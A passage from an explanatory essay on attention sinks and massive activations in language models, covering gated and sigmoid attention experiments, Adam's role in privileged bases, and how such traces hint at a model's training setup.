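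More recent studies have traced the source of the large values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this moves the token's vector towards a direction that an MLP layer then amplifies, and in nearly all the models tested this happens whatever the first token is. Full stops and line breaks can acquire large values in a similar way, because some heads make them attend mainly to themselves. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to a single coordinate, fixed for each model, in the input of one MLP layer.

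### Whether sinks do useful work

Xiao and colleagues treated the first token as a place for surplus attention. Barbero and colleagues think sinks have a more important function, which is to slow the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer does some of this mixing, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink slows the process because it adds almost nothing.

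They tested the idea by changing one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected other tokens' vectors much more when the prompt lacked the beginning marker. This is suggestive, but removing the marker may also disturb the model in other ways, since the model learned to rely on it.

In a better test, small models were trained on the same total amount of text but with different context lengths. More tokens mean more mixing, so longer contexts should produce more sinks. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost none, and sinks became much more common as the context grew. The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction. However, Gu and colleagues compared five model families at their lower threshold and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

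*BOS Summary* (2026) cites another view, that the sink contains structured information about the whole input and influences what the model writes. In the language models that Sun and colleagues tested, the massive values can't contain much of this information, because replacing them with constants did no harm. The rest of the first token's vector can't contain it either in a model where tokens receive no information from later ones.

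The surplus and mixing accounts are compatible, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. But if sinks were useful in themselves, removing them should make a model worse.

### Changing the attention rule

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small models, with about 60 million parameters apart from the token matrices, and changed one thing at a time. Some of the most informative changes were to softmax:

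| Attention rule | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key, whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, with no requirement that weights add up to one | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, with weights rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |

A sigmoid turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. With the sigmoid, the sink disappeared, and it returned when the researchers made the weights add up to one again. This is strong evidence that requiring the weights to add up to one produces the sink in these models. At a billion parameters, replacing softmax with a sigmoid without this requirement reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

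With the extra key added, 73% of the heads developed a sink there. When Gu and colleagues paired this key with a large fixed value instead of a zero value, the sink moved back to the first token. So the heads needed a default target for attention that added little to the residual stream, and the first token was only one possible target. Sun and colleagues had earlier added a learned key and value to each head of GPT-2, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance.

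Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, ran a larger test at Alibaba. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token:

```
gated output = output × sigmoid(x · W_gate)
```

A head can now copy nothing by closing its gate. The table compares versions of a 15-billion-parameter model.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
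|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| The same, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |
| On the values, before the head combines them | 29.7% | 125 |

The gate on each head's output also improved the model's predictions. A gate that could close only halfway left the sink almost intact, as one would expect if heads use the sink to avoid copying anything.

Massive activations may help to create sinks in ordinary models, but they aren't necessary. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from massive activations that arise in one layer, rather than from softmax. But in the last row, gating the values removed most of the massive activations and left a considerable sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a test in which a gate halved the largest values, while attention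 to the first token stayed within the normal variation between seeds. Adding a gate therefore doesn't guarantee the large reduction that Qiu and colleagues found.

Softmax may not be the whole explanation either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar sink in Mamba, which has no softmax attention. When Mamba's calculations are rewritten in a form that resembles attention weights, the first token has the greatest influence, increasingly so in deeper layers. This measure differs from the one used for transformers, so the two effects may have different causes. But in both architectures the first token can influence every later token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the first token's special role to this position and to the fact that later tokens can't influence it.

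### Coordinates that should not matter

The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B occupy two particular coordinates of the residual stream. This is odd because the stream's coordinates have no fixed meaning, and a large feature in a random direction would spread over many of them.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of a related pattern, in which some coordinates have unusually large values at many tokens. They measured it with kurtosis, which for numbers that average about zero is:

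```
kurtosis = average of x^4 / (average of x^2)^2
```

Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, so a stream with no special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3. Replacing one of 1,280 normally distributed numbers with a value 20 times the usual size raises the kurtosis to about 74. The paper's 200-million-parameter model had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation of its stream the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

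They ruled out two explanations. The standard rescaling step treats some coordinates slightly differently from others, but a model whose rescaling step treats them all alike had the same pattern. Rounding errors might also favour keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates. If that mattered, rotating the trained model should have damaged it, but its predictions hardly changed. They also trained a model in which every layer worked in its own randomly rotated coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and the large values almost vanished.

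That left the optimizer, Adam, as the most likely cause. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent changes the weights in the ratio 3:1, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If the coordinates were rotated so that the gradient lay along one axis, Adam's first step would be parallel to the gradient. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam therefore moves in a direction that depends on the choice of coordinates.

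Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they hadn't trained a model without it. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once using gradient descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike. The kurtosis rose with Adam to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution, but stayed at about 3 with momentum. The model trained without Adam needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

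Caples and Neuhaus call this conclusive. It nearly is for their model, though they don't know how Adam produces the alignment, and results from one small model can't rule out other contributing causes in large ones. It is also uncertain how far the result explains massive activations. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B with large values at many tokens, but the two coordinates that held massive activations were not among them.

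Another optimizer, Muon, leaves a different trace. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating its entries separately. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that the singular values of trained matrices, which are the strengths of their rank-one parts, were nearly equal with Muon and uneven with Adam. An analyst can calculate these values from the weights alone.

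### Working out how a model was trained

IDA identifies a program's compiler from its startup code, and an attention sink can similarly show how engineers prepared the training text. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models in several ways, then tested each with and without a marker at the beginning of the text.

| Training text | Test text | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
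| Marker always in first position | With marker | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Marker always in first position | Without marker | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Marker only between documents | With marker | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Marker only between documents | Without marker | 65.2% | 2.70 |

If removing the marker makes a model's sinks vanish, its developers probably put one at the start of every training sequence, and if nothing changes, they probably didn't. Nearly equal singular values would suggest that they used Muon rather than Adam. These are reasonable inferences from controlled comparisons, but none of the studies tried to identify the training method of an unfamiliar model. Other choices also affect the traces. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, for example, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41% before it began to harm the model badly.

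### The four questions applied to traces of training

People chose softmax, the left-to-right processing of text and the optimizer, but they did not plan the attention sink. Training produces it because attention heads need a way to do nothing. Compiler idioms are more deliberate, since someone wrote the rule that emits `xor eax, eax`, though by Chen's account chance also played a large part in how `xor` became preferred over `sub`.

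Sinks occur in several model families, at sizes from 14 million to 405 billion parameters, so they recur more widely than any individual neuron. The details vary by model. For example, LLaMA2-13B has its massive activations in coordinates 2100 and 4743, not 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token. Designers can remove the whole pattern by adding a gate or an extra key, just as changing a compiler's optimization level can replace one idiom with another.

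A short run on almost any text, including random tokens, is enough to find an attention sink. Measuring kurtosis is about as easy, and checking singular values doesn't require running the model.

When a head gives nearly all its attention on a text to a sink with a small value vector, an analyst can leave that head out of the explanation. They can't delete the sink itself, since Llama-2-13B collapsed without its first tokens. The sink also isn't evidence of what the network has learned. Gu and colleagues tested 17 kinds of text and found that the subject made almost no difference to the sink. Barbero's apostrophe head has the same default as thousands of other heads and differs from them only in what it does after an apostrophe.
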